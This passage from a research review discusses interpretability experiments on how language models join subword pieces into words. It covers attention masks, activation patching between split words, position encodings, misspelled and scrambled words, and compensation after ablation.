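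Two checks would test whether a mask that blocks attention among a word's characters works correctly (author's proposal). The first is to change the "F" of "France" to a "B". If the mask covers every layer, the states at the other five letters must stay the same, because none of them can attend to the first letter. Any change larger than the random variation would mean that the mask lets information through. The second is to mask only the question mark. A single character has no others to block, so if the output changes, the code is also stopping characters from attending to themselves.

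A correct mask with good controls can show that the model needs to read certain positions, but not that the answer depends on what they contain. Saha Roy tested these claims separately. When Qwen3-14B wrote a diagnosis code after mentioning a similar one, one head gave 33% of its attention to the earlier mention, compared with 2% for random heads. The head's effect on the choice of code depended on this attention, since blocking it removed the whole effect and blocking matched positions elsewhere removed none.

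Saha Roy then replaced the earlier code in the text, either with filler or with a different code. Both edits weakened the model's preference for the code it had written, but he found no difference between their effects. If the model were using the identity of the earlier code, the effects should probably have differed. He concludes that the edits don't establish that the model uses the code's identity, and that they may only have disrupted the text.

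Masking "France" also leaves open whether the model lost the word or was disrupted more generally. A stronger test would replace the model's internal state for "France" with its state for another country's name and check whether the answer changes to that country's capital. Masking can't do this because it removes information without putting anything specific in its place.

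## Swapping signals between split words

In June 2026, Busigin and Pinter used a technique called activation patching to trace how models join the pieces of a word, without blocking any attention. They ran a model on two split words, saved an internal activation from the first run and inserted it at the same place in the second. If the model then behaves as though it had received the first word, the activation must have carried information about that word.

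### Splits that work and splits that fail

The method needs a measure of whether the model has joined the pieces. Busigin and Pinter took words that have a token of their own, such as "advanced", and ran the model once on that token and once on a split version. They then compared the state at the last piece with the state at the single token:

$$c = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{single}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}}\rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{single}}\rVert}$$

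They call this cosine similarity canonicity and measure it near the end of the network, at layer 30 in Llama 2-7B. A canonicity of 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

Two splits of the same word can give very different results. "Advanced" works as "ad" + "vanced" but fails as "advance" + "d", even though "advance" is the word's stem. After the lone "d", the model predicts endings that would make "draft" or "diet", so it seems to treat the "d" as the start of a new word. Similarly, "shown" has a canonicity of 0.96 when split as "sh" + "own", and the model's predictions are almost the same as for the whole word. Canonicity drops to 0.29 for "show" + "n", where the most likely continuation is "ights", as in "nights".

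Canonicity predicts the model's next token well. In the top fifth of splits by canonicity (average 0.97), the model's most likely next token was the same as after the single token 78% of the time. In the bottom fifth (average 0.65), it was the same 24% of the time. Busigin and Pinter picked the layer where similarity tracked the predictions best, which guarantees some of this agreement. But layers at the same distance from the end did best or nearly best in all twelve models they tested, so the result probably isn't due to a lucky choice of layer.

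### Pairs that share a piece

The main experiment uses pairs of split words in which one split works and the other fails. Some pairs share their last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Both runs start with the same embedding at "or", so only attention can make its state different. Other pairs share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". In these, attention brings almost the same information from "fo", and the difference comes from the last piece.

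For Llama 2-7B, Busigin and Pinter collected 12,663 pairs, of which 6,254 share the first piece. They kept only pairs with a canonicity gap of at least 0.30. Each prompt contained just a start token and the two pieces.

To test attention, they saved the output of Layer 1 attention at "or" in the "po" + "or" run and inserted it into the "err" + "or" run. They scored the result by its similarity to "poor", not to "error". If $c_{\text{fail}}$ and $c_{\text{work}}$ are the scores of the two normal runs and $c_{\text{swap}}$ is the score after the swap, the share of the gap closed is

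$$G = \frac{c_{\text{swap}} - c_{\text{fail}}}{c_{\text{work}} - c_{\text{fail}}}$$

On average the swap raised the score from 0.44 to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap to the working split's score of 0.91. In pairs that share the first piece, the same attention swap closed only 1% of the gap, but swapping the output of the Layer 1 MLP closed 52%.

The 1% doesn't mean that attention is irrelevant in "folder", because the swap replaced a vector with nearly the same vector. Within these pairs, the two attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.948. Three attention heads carry most of the signal. The output of the strongest, head 27, had a similarity of 0.998 within these pairs and 0.144 between words with different first pieces. Its output therefore depends on the first piece and hardly at all on the piece that follows, so it can't represent the whole word, which depends on both.

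A toy example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows why the pairs have to share a piece. In the example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Inserting the head's normal output into a run on two random words doesn't restore "Prize", because "Peace" is missing too. "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" share their last piece, so the attention signal can have an effect by itself (author's inference).

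The MLP result is a little harder to interpret, because an MLP that processed "lder" and ignored "fo" would also give different outputs for "folder" and "food", and swapping them might change the result. Swapping MLP outputs between "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" is a stricter test of composition, because an MLP that ignored the attention signal would give the same output in both runs (author's inference).

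The 53% measures how far one signal moves the model from "err" + "or" towards "poor". The gap between them includes the difference between two words as well as the difference between a good and a bad split, so the 53% is not the share of word-building that Layer 1 does.

### What the controls exclude

Any foreign activation might change the model's behaviour, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the swap with the attention output from an unrelated word, such as "ta" + "ble". They measured how often the model's top next token matched the one it predicts after the single token "poor". The rate was 3.5% for the failed splits and 60.4% for the working splits. The partner's attention output raised the failed splits' rate to 27.6%, closing 42% of the gap, while the unrelated word's output raised it to 3.9%, closing 1%.

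This control rules out general disruption as the main explanation and shows that the content of the signal matters, which a mask can't show. On canonicity, the unrelated signal closed slightly more of the gap (8%), so about 45 of the 53 points depend on using the right word (author's calculation).

The size of the effect depends on the measure. The attention swap closed 42% of the gap in the top prediction, 46% in the overlap of the top five, and 60% in KL divergence, which compares the full distributions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that the choice of metric and of corrupted input can change what a patching experiment seems to show. Here all three measures support the same conclusion, but the size of the effect can't be stated more precisely than "about half".

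The other control tests whether early attention has this effect between any two neighbouring tokens. Busigin and Pinter built 1,000 two-word sequences and paired them like the split words, for example "the cat" with "a cat". These sequences have no single-token version, so the researchers scored both kinds of pair by similarity to the normal run that supplied the signal. The swap closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for two-word sequences.

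So the large effect isn't a general property of Layer 1 attention. But "the" and "cat" are only loosely connected and don't make something new together, as "po" and "or" do. A better comparison might be pairs of words that form a fixed phrase, such as "ice cream" (author's proposal). If these pairs behaved like split words, the mechanism would join familiar combinations in general. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* makes this plausible, since the GPT-2 head that links "sap" with "iens" also links "Michael" with "Jackson". The researchers also selected the split words, but not pairs like "the cat", for a large gap in canonicity.

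The best evidence for a word unit would be an error that depends on the content of a state, and these results come close to that. The model received "err" and "or", but after the swap it often continued as if it had read "poor". The test covers only the next token, which the model predicts from the altered position itself, so it doesn't show that later positions would also treat the word as "poor".

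### Relays in longer words

The model has more ways to move the signal when a word has more than two pieces. Busigin and Pinter built pairs of words with up to six pieces each that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They swapped the whole state at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2-7B, that was Layer 2 for two-piece words and Layer 6 for six-piece words. A third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

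Both the number of pieces and the distance to the differing piece matter. In three-piece words that differed only in the middle piece, the 80% point came at Layer 3, compared with Layer 5 when the first piece differed.

The researchers reversed the swap to find out what the middle pieces do. In a working run, they replaced the state at a middle piece with the state from the failed partner. Both words have the same token there, so the two states can differ only in information from the first piece. If canonicity at the last piece falls, the middle piece was passing that information on.

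It did fall, and each middle piece mattered most during a window of two or three layers. The window came one layer later for each successive piece, as we would expect if a signal were travelling from piece to piece.

Corrupting one middle piece did only modest damage. Corrupting all of them at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The damage from corrupting them together was 1.4 times the sum of the damage from corrupting each one alone in four-piece words, and 1.6 times in five-piece words. This suggests that the relays partly compensate for one another, so corrupting them one at a time underestimates their importance.

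Even the joint corruption left most of the canonicity intact. The last piece can also attend to the first one directly, and relays in other layers were still working (author's inference). A knockout therefore has to block attention between every pair of pieces in the word, because blocking only the direct connection between the first and last pieces would leave the relays in place.

### Twelve models and their position encodings

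Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. Attention first brings a signal from the earlier pieces, and the MLP then combines it with the last piece. The number of layers this takes varies with how the model encodes token order.

Six of the models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. If $R_t$ is the rotation at position $t$, the attention score depends on

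$$(R_t q_t)^{\top}(R_i k_i) = q_t^{\top} R_{i-t}\, k_i$$

so position enters only as the distance between the two tokens. Five older models, from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, instead add a learned vector for each absolute position to the token embedding. BLOOM-7B1 uses a third method, ALiBi, which lowers the attention score in proportion to distance.

According to the paper's summary, models with rotary encoding join the pieces of a word over 1 to 5 layers, and models with learned positions do so over 5 to 10. The table gives the 80% point for nine of the twelve models.

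| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
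| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a rotary head can pick out the previous token in a single step, while a model with learned positions first has to determine which token that is. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) offers some support, since it finds a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token and relies mostly on the fastest rotations.

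But GPT-2 doesn't seem to need several layers to find nearby tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* shows that the first layer of GPT-2 gives more attention to close tokens, whatever they are. Its learned position vectors contain one component that works much like ALiBi and another that resembles a wave. The bias may be too broad to single out the previous token, in which case the hypothesis could still hold, but learned positions alone don't prevent early attention to neighbours (author's inference).

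The models also differ in other ways. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are the closest comparison. They share a tokenizer and training data but use different position encodings, and GPT-J is more than four times as large. Swapping the state after Layer 1 closed 82.8% of the gap for two-piece words in GPT-J and 4.0% in GPT-Neo. Training two models that differ only in position encoding would settle whether the encoding is the cause (author's proposal).

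### Which layers a knockout should cover

Once the swap at the last piece closes 80% of the gap, little information remains for the later layers to copy from the earlier position. They can still attend to "err" there, yet the final state is close to "poor". A within-word mask that starts after this point should therefore barely affect word-building, and a mask meant to prevent word-building has to start earlier (author's inference).

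The mask should start at the first layer, because most of the information has already arrived by the 80% point. Interpretability software often numbers layers from zero, and under that numbering a mask that starts at Layer 1 leaves the first layer open.

If masks run through the last layer, their harm should fade as the starting layer nears 80% of the model's depth. A mask that tests whether the model can still join the pieces of a word late should end at that depth (author's proposal).

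The character-masking results fit this timetable. Yang and colleagues, whose three main models all use rotary encoding, found that masks did much more harm when they started early. Their mask on the first five layers would cover the 80% point for four-piece words in Llama 2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. It may end slightly too early for words split into more characters, such as the seven in "natural", because Llama 2-7B doesn't reach the 80% point for six-piece words until Layer 6 (author's inference).

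In older models, the mask has to cover many more layers. For a four-piece word in GPT-2 XL, the 80% point is Layer 17. Geva and colleagues deleted attention updates in ten layers of that model, so much of the joining of pieces may still have happened (author's inference).

### Retrieving a word or composing it

Kaplan and colleagues think the MLP retrieves the word from a stored lexicon, whereas Busigin and Pinter describe a continuous transformation of the attention signal and the last piece.

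The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", because the model may combine several stored vectors to represent one word and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer. Any MLP computes a sum of this kind:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, v_i$$

The vectors $v_i$ are fixed after training, and $g_i(x)$ measures how strongly the input activates each one. It is correct both to call the $v_i$ stored entries and to say that the sum changes continuously with $x$ (author's observation). It is still unclear whether a particular word uses a few vectors of its own or many vectors shared with other words.

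The model needs some stored knowledge in either case. Nothing about "po" and "or" implies a lack of money, so the model must have learned that together they spell "poor". A general rule for combining meanings might work for "eat" + "ing", but not for an arbitrary split like "po" + "or" (author's inference).

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of simple composition in six models. They took 3,432 English words that each have their own token and split each word into two pieces that are also tokens. They fed each piece to the model separately, added the two resulting vectors, and learned a rotation that maps these sums onto the vectors of the whole words. They then tested whether the rotation brought new sums closest to the vector of the right word.

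In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, matches were common in both early and late layers. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, the match was good until the last layers. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it was moderate at the embeddings and dropped sharply almost immediately afterward, which Peng and colleagues attribute to non-linear composition or memorization. Words with internal structure, such as "prepared" or "hotpot", matched better than roots in every model.

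When Peng and colleagues gave the models both pieces together and added the states at the two positions, the Llama models matched well in their middle layers. The researchers see this as possible evidence of more memorization. But the state at the second piece may already represent the whole word, in which case adding the first state contributes nothing. Testing the second state alone would show whether it represents the whole word (author's proposal).

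The experiment with separate pieces has a different weakness, because the model receives only one piece at a time and never combines them. A good match therefore shows how its vectors relate to one another, not how it processes a split word (author's inference). The study is better evidence that model families differ. Its Llama models are newer than Llama 2, which Busigin and Pinter studied most closely, so a finding about composition in Llama 2 may not carry over to them.

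Unfamiliar words would be a more direct test. If the MLP retrieves whole words, the model should have no single state for a word it never learned. If the MLP instead builds them from their pieces, a new but regular word such as "unpurpleness" should still get a usable state at its last piece (author's proposal).

### Limits of the method

Canonicity requires a single-token version of the word for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could study only words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, which they split artificially. They point out that the method cannot be applied to rare words, technical terms and names, where joining probably matters most. The study leaves open whether the same mechanism handles "unhappiness", which the tokenizer always splits.

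The reference is also a state the model computes. A split word could end up in a different state that still works well for later layers, yet it would score as a partial failure on canonicity. This may happen occasionally, since even the bottom fifth of splits gave the normal next token 24% of the time.

Character input raises a further difficulty because every word split into characters ends in a single letter, and the failures of "advance" + "d" and "show" + "n" suggest that the model has trouble assembling a word there. A prompt written entirely in characters might help, because the model can use the earlier text to identify a lone letter as the continuation of a word (author's inference). Yang and colleagues found similar recovery curves for characters and for random splits into longer fragments, so the two kinds of input may not differ much in this respect.

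Most of the experiments used words without context. To check whether the results apply to ordinary text, Busigin and Pinter looked for a direction in the early states that separates good splits from bad ones. In Llama 2-7B, a direction fitted on isolated words at Layer 2 also separated the splits of new words in Wikipedia sentences, with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They compared only the top and bottom fifths of splits, which makes the task easier. The direction may also partly detect the last piece itself, since a lone "n" or "d" is a sign of a bad split in any word (author's inference).

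### What a swap and a cut can each establish

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Inserting an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting an activation from a failing run into a working one tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary. The swap from "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" tests sufficiency. It shows that the Layer 1 signal can take the model about halfway to "poor" when the last piece is already right, but not that the model would fail without that signal.

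A knockout tests whether the blocked attention is necessary, and it can do so on whole tasks, including questions about naturally split words. But it removes everything that attention carried and inflates the remaining attention weights. Swapping the attention output doesn't inflate the weights, and it inserts a vector that the model produces in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda say that swaps generally keep a model closer to its normal states than ablations do, and they recommend swaps in most situations.

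Redundancy affects cutting and restoring differently. If either of two routes is enough, cutting one has no effect, but restoring one in a failing run does. If the model needs both routes, cutting either does harm, but restoring only one has no effect. The relays are partly redundant, and the model needs both the attention signal and the last piece, so neither method alone would find the whole mechanism (author's inference).

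The two methods could also be combined in a rescue experiment (author's proposal). Researchers would mask attention within a word in every layer, then insert the normal Layer 1 attention output at the last piece. If the model recovered, the mask did harm by removing that signal. If it recovered equally well with the signal from an unrelated word, the signal's content wouldn't matter. If neither signal helped, either the model needs signals from more layers or the mask disrupted something else.

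Swapping signals between country names would test whether later positions use the word as a unit (author's proposal). "Fin" + "land" and "Po" + "land" share their last piece. In "The capital of Finland is", researchers could give "land" the attention signal from "Poland" and leave "Fin" in place. They should check the probabilities of Warsaw and Helsinki separately, because Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the difference between two answers can shift when a patch merely damages the model. A clear rise for Warsaw would mean the answer depends on the state at "land". If the model still answered Helsinki even though that state had moved most of the way to "Poland", later positions would probably be attending to "Fin" directly.

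## Interventions on misspelled and scrambled words

Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" keeps its letters in order. A misspelling such as "porblem" is harder because its pieces don't spell a real word, so the model has to infer which word the writer meant. If attention between pieces builds words, it should matter at least as much for misspellings. Researchers have measured attention in damaged words, removed the parts of models that respond to these words, and changed how much attention the words receive. None of these experiments blocked only the attention between a word's pieces.

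### Reading from the pieces and reading between them

Suppose a tokenizer splits "porblem" into "por", "ble" and "m", and 50 more tokens follow. In each layer, three attention edges connect the pieces to one another, and 150 let the later tokens attend to the pieces (author's calculation). Blocking the three edges, as Yang and colleagues did with characters, tests whether the model needs to assemble the word. Blocking the 150 instead removes the word from the context of all the later tokens.

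| Attention blocked in every layer | Effect on the last piece | Effect on later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Among the pieces | Loses the earlier pieces | Can still read each piece separately |
| From later positions to the pieces | None | Lose the word |

Blocking later positions from attending to the word can't show whether the model assembled it. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the block would not change the states at the word's three pieces. A decoder would recover "problem" from the state at "m" just as often, but the model's answer could get much worse because no later position could attend to the word. The answer would get worse in the same way if the word were a single token (author's inference).

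### Scrambled letters

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, measured attention among the pieces of scrambled words. They took words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer keeps whole and shuffled some of the letters between the first and the last, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp". The scramble ratio is the share of these inner letters they shuffled. They measured reconstruction as the cosine similarity between the state at the scrambled word's last piece and that of the intact word. This is the same similarity used for canonicity, but computed at every layer.

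In Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, the two states were unrelated at the start and became more similar with depth. By the final layer, their similarity was nearly perfect for words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled, but only about 0.5 for fully scrambled words. In the 70B model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this model reinterprets such words as unrelated ones.

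Replacing the surrounding words with underscores made little difference to the similarity, even for fully scrambled words, so it must come mostly from the word's own letters. The earlier letters can reach the last piece only through attention. But some of the similarity may come from the last piece alone or from features that most late states share. Comparing the scrambled word with an unrelated intact word would provide a baseline (author's proposal).

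Their attention measure adds up, over all heads $h$ in a layer, the weight that the last piece gives to every piece $t$ of its own word $T$:

$$\text{AttentionSelf} = \sum_{h}\sum_{t \in T} A_h(t_{\text{last}},\, t)$$

Attention to the word increased with the scramble ratio in every layer, including the first. In the two smaller models, it fluctuated through the network and rose near the end, along with the similarity. In the 70B model, it stayed low for much of the second half and then rose sharply in the last layers. The similarity levelled off and then dipped slightly there, so more attention to the word didn't bring better reconstruction.

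The sum also depends on the number of pieces. It has one term for an intact word, which is a single token, and perhaps four or five for a scrambled one. If heavier scrambling produces more pieces, the total can rise even if attention to each piece does not increase (author's inference).

### Misspelled words and words that are merely split

A fairer comparison would be a correctly spelled word split into the same number of pieces. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They gave ten models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, so "a young swan" should produce "cygnet". They kept the definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important token. "Young" might become "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". In the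 comparison set, "young" was spelled correctly but given to the model as "y" and "oung".

They then looked for neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, that were more active for misspelled words than for either intact or split ones:

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\; s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

Here $s_n$ is the average activation of neuron $n$ at the chosen words and just before the answer. They called the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons". Many of these were in the early layers in Gemma 2 and in the late layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. All the models had some in the middle layers.

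Subtracting the split words removes the effect of having more pieces, but it also removes much of what a within-word knockout is meant to test. A neuron that helps join "y" with "oung" and also "you" with "neg" gets a low score, so the method would miss it (author's inference).

Setting the typo neurons to zero in Gemma-2-2B lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, whereas removing random neurons left it at 87%. Removing the typo neurons also lowered accuracy on correctly spelled definitions, from 100% to 84%. In six of the ten models, accuracy fell by more points on correct spelling than on misspellings; in three it fell by fewer, and in one the losses were equal (author's calculation). These neurons contribute to accuracy, but apparently not by handling typos in particular. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that they also process general grammatical or morphological features.

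The results for attention heads were less consistent. The researchers chose the 1.5% of heads whose attention became most unusually concentrated or spread out in misspelled prompts. Removing these heads from Qwen2.5-3B lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 92% to 41%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 88%. In Gemma-2-27B, accuracy fell from 95% to 67% without the chosen heads and to 33% without the random ones. In the Llama models, removing either set left accuracy below 20%. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so an unlucky choice of random heads could explain some of these differences.

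Removing a head also stops its attention between different words, so even a consistent result wouldn't show that the model needs attention between the pieces of a word. Tsuji's team also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish parts of the model that correct typos from parts that typos disrupt. One of the chosen heads in Gemma-2-9B normally recognises sentence boundaries, and they think typos impair it.

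### Reducing attention to damaged words

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether models attend too much to misspelled words. In 10% of the words in a prompt, they either replaced one letter with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 51.8% with replacements and to 42.0% with swaps. Adding fillers such as "um" did not reduce accuracy. With swaps, the pieces of the misspelled words received about 10% of all attention in Llama and 31% in Qwen3.5-9B.

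If that attention were wasted, reducing it should help. To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how far each token's hidden state $h_j$ was from the average state $\bar h$ and reduced the attention to distant ones:

$$s_j = \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert, \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\sigma(-\lambda s_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ was 0.5 or 0.9. Accuracy fell further, by up to 0.31 (31 points) on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model uses the damaged pieces to partly reconstruct the intended words.

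The experiment doesn't show that the model builds word-level representations, because the formula reduces attention to a token from every position. This weakens the exchange among the word's pieces, but it also limits the information that the rest of the prompt gets from the word. A model that never combined pieces into words would also do worse if it couldn't use an important name or number (author's inference).

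The formula also selects tokens by their hidden states, not their spelling. Even a token with the average state has its weight halved, since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. At a distance of 10 with $\lambda = 0.9$, the weight falls to about 0.01% of its original value (author's calculation). The first token in a text often has an unusually large hidden state, so the formula may suppress it most. That alone could explain part of the fall, since blocking the first position also did damage in the factual-recall experiments (author's inference).

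The study doesn't report results for the same suppression on correctly spelled prompts, which would show how much harm the suppression does when there is nothing to reconstruct. A related test on two other question sets moved attention away from tokens with outlying states, and accuracy fell by only 1 to 4 points.

Hiding a word from later positions can still help to interpret a within-word mask, because it shows how much the model loses without the word. Let $A$ be the accuracy with no mask, $A_{\text{among}}$ the accuracy with attention blocked among the pieces, and $A_{\text{to}}$ the accuracy with attention blocked from later positions to the pieces. Then

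$$r = \frac{A - A_{\text{among}}}{A - A_{\text{to}}}$$

compares the two losses. If $r$ is near 0, the model can manage without combining the pieces inside the word. If it is near 1, isolating the pieces costs about as much as losing the word. A value clearly above 1 would mean that the isolated pieces do more harm than having no word at all, which would point to general disruption (author's proposal).

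### Which misspellings do the harm

Even the original loss of accuracy on GSM8K may have little to do with words. When a swap affected a number, Zhu's models failed 77% of the problems they had previously solved, compared with 33% when it didn't. Swapping the digits of "48" gives "84" (author's example), and a model that reads "84" correctly will still give the wrong answer.

The number of pieces doesn't determine the loss of accuracy either. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95% of a sample of GSM8K problems with correct spelling and 79% with swaps. Simulated scanning errors split the text into more pieces than swaps did, but the model still solved 91%. Zhu's team think the pieces produced by scanning errors are more familiar.

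Another comparison was meant to separate the effect of fragmentation from that of length. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B normally scored 69.4%. It scored 64.2% with wrong keys, 66.2% with neutral words added to reach the same length, and 68.2% with swaps. Swaps had lowered the same model's score by 28 points in the main experiment, so this comparison can't explain that larger loss.

The better control compares misspellings in relevant and irrelevant text. The researchers took mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in that sentence or in an equally long part that the answer depended on. Misspelling the relevant part lowered the score by 21.0 points, while misspelling the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 (95% interval −1.2 to 6.2). The damaged pieces received extra attention in both cases. General disruption therefore explains little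 of the loss, although the model may have needed the relevant text without needing to assemble its pieces into words.

### Restoring attention and content separately

A misspelling changes both the model's input tokens and its attention pattern. Zhu and colleagues separated these changes with a factorial design. They took the attention pattern from either the correct or the misspelled prompt, took the input embeddings from either prompt, and tested all four combinations.

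They first ran the correct prompt and saved every head's attention scores before the softmax. Next, they matched each position $p$ in the misspelled prompt with a position $\pi(p)$ in the correct one, so that "por", "ble" and "m" would all match "problem". To restore attention, they replaced the scores in the misspelled run with

$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{clean}}\bigl(\pi(p), \pi(q)\bigr) - \log K_{\pi(q)}$$

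where $K_{\pi(q)}$ is the number of pieces matched to the same correct token. Subtracting $\log K$ divides the token's exponentiated score by $K$, so that together the pieces receive the share of attention that the whole word would have had. To restore content, they replaced each piece's embedding with that of the correct token. With three pieces, the embedding of "problem" appears three times.

The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to swapped letters each combination recovered, on 100 GSM8K problems per model. The fourth combination, the misspelled prompt alone, counts as 0%, so a negative value means that the model did worse than with that prompt alone. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

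| Model | Points lost to swaps | Correct attention only | Correct embeddings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% [−88, −8] | +56% [+24, +88] | +71% [+41, +103] |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% [−87, +10] | +25% [−8, +56] | +54% [+17, +94] |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% [−164, −3] | −27% [−100, +15] | +45% [+9, +79] |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% [−625, −64] | +21% [−100, +83] | −50% [−300, +18] |

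Restoring correct attention alone clearly hurt three models. In Llama, it lowered accuracy by another 14 points (author's calculation). Restoring correct embeddings alone clearly helped only Llama, while restoring both helped every model except Qwen. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention is useful only when the content it draws on is intact. They measure this by the interaction, which is the recovery from restoring both minus the two separate recoveries. It was clearly positive in all four models, ranging from 54 to 132 percentage points.

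Restoring both the attention and the embeddings should recover 100% if it recreated the correct prompt, as giving the model the original tokens did. The shortfall suggests that the procedure itself does harm, perhaps because of the repeated embeddings. If inserting attention does a fixed amount of harm, that harm affects the attention-only and combined conditions equally, so it cancels in the interaction. The same is true of the embeddings (author's derivation). The interaction is therefore more trustworthy than the individual results. However, any attention pattern taken from another prompt might do harm when it doesn't fit the content. Inserting the misspelled prompt's attention into the correct prompt would test this (author's proposal).

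Correct attention also overwrites the attention among the pieces. In the correct prompt, "problem" is one token, so that run has no attention pattern among "por", "ble" and "m" to copy. The formula gives every pair of these pieces the same score, which makes "m" attend equally to all three in every head. If some heads had attended mostly to "por" to help identify the word, that pattern is lost (author's derivation). Correct attention could therefore do harm because later positions read damaged content, as Zhu's team believe, or because the pieces no longer combine properly.

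Researchers could separate these explanations by inserting the correct scores in two stages, first changing only how later positions attend to the pieces, then changing only how the pieces attend to one another (author's proposal). If the second change caused most of the harm, attention among the pieces probably helps the model infer the intended word.

A more direct test would block attention between the pieces of misspelled words that are needed for the answer, excluding numbers (author's proposal). Researchers would then check whether the intended word could still be decoded at the last piece, as it could for most of the misspelled words that Kaplan and colleagues tested. Repeating the test on correctly spelled words with the same number of pieces would show whether inferring a misspelled word depends more on this attention than joining the pieces of a familiar word does.

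## When the model compensates for a cut

Suppose researchers block attention between "un", "h" and "appiness" in every layer, and the model still answers correctly. The blocked connections may still matter in normal use, because the experiment measures performance after the rest of the network has responded to their loss.

### Self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported an early case of self-repair in GPT-2 small, where some attention heads took over supplying a missing name after researchers knocked out the heads that normally do it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation between whole layers.

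Using 1,209 prompts about facts, researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model with that layer's output from other prompts. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output adds to the answer's logit (its score before the final softmax) when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit falls when later layers can respond to the replacement. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although damage that spreads to later layers should usually make it larger. When a middle layer's output was replaced, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Measured by total effect, a layer that directly adds 3 to the logit would then seem to add only 0.9 (author's calculation).

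Some of the restoration came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs. These normally suppress the model's top answer, but they suppressed it less once a layer supporting that answer was removed.

Normalization can also compensate for a cut. The model divides the final vector by a measure of its size before producing the output. Removing one contribution usually makes the vector smaller, so the division amplifies the others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this amplification for 90.7% of its test tokens when a head's output was replaced with its output on another text, and for all of them when the output was set to zero.

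### Compensation that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components, which they call counterweights, always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. When researchers delete the signal, the opposition disappears too, so the deletion weakens the answer less than expected. In their account, the model does not detect damage and react to it, although the name "self-repair" suggests that it does.

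A full deletion can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it gives only one point. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite truth value but otherwise the same wording. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. If such a neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

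$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it no longer separates true from false, and at −1 it takes its partner's value. At each dose they measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$ to the right verdict. They predicted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

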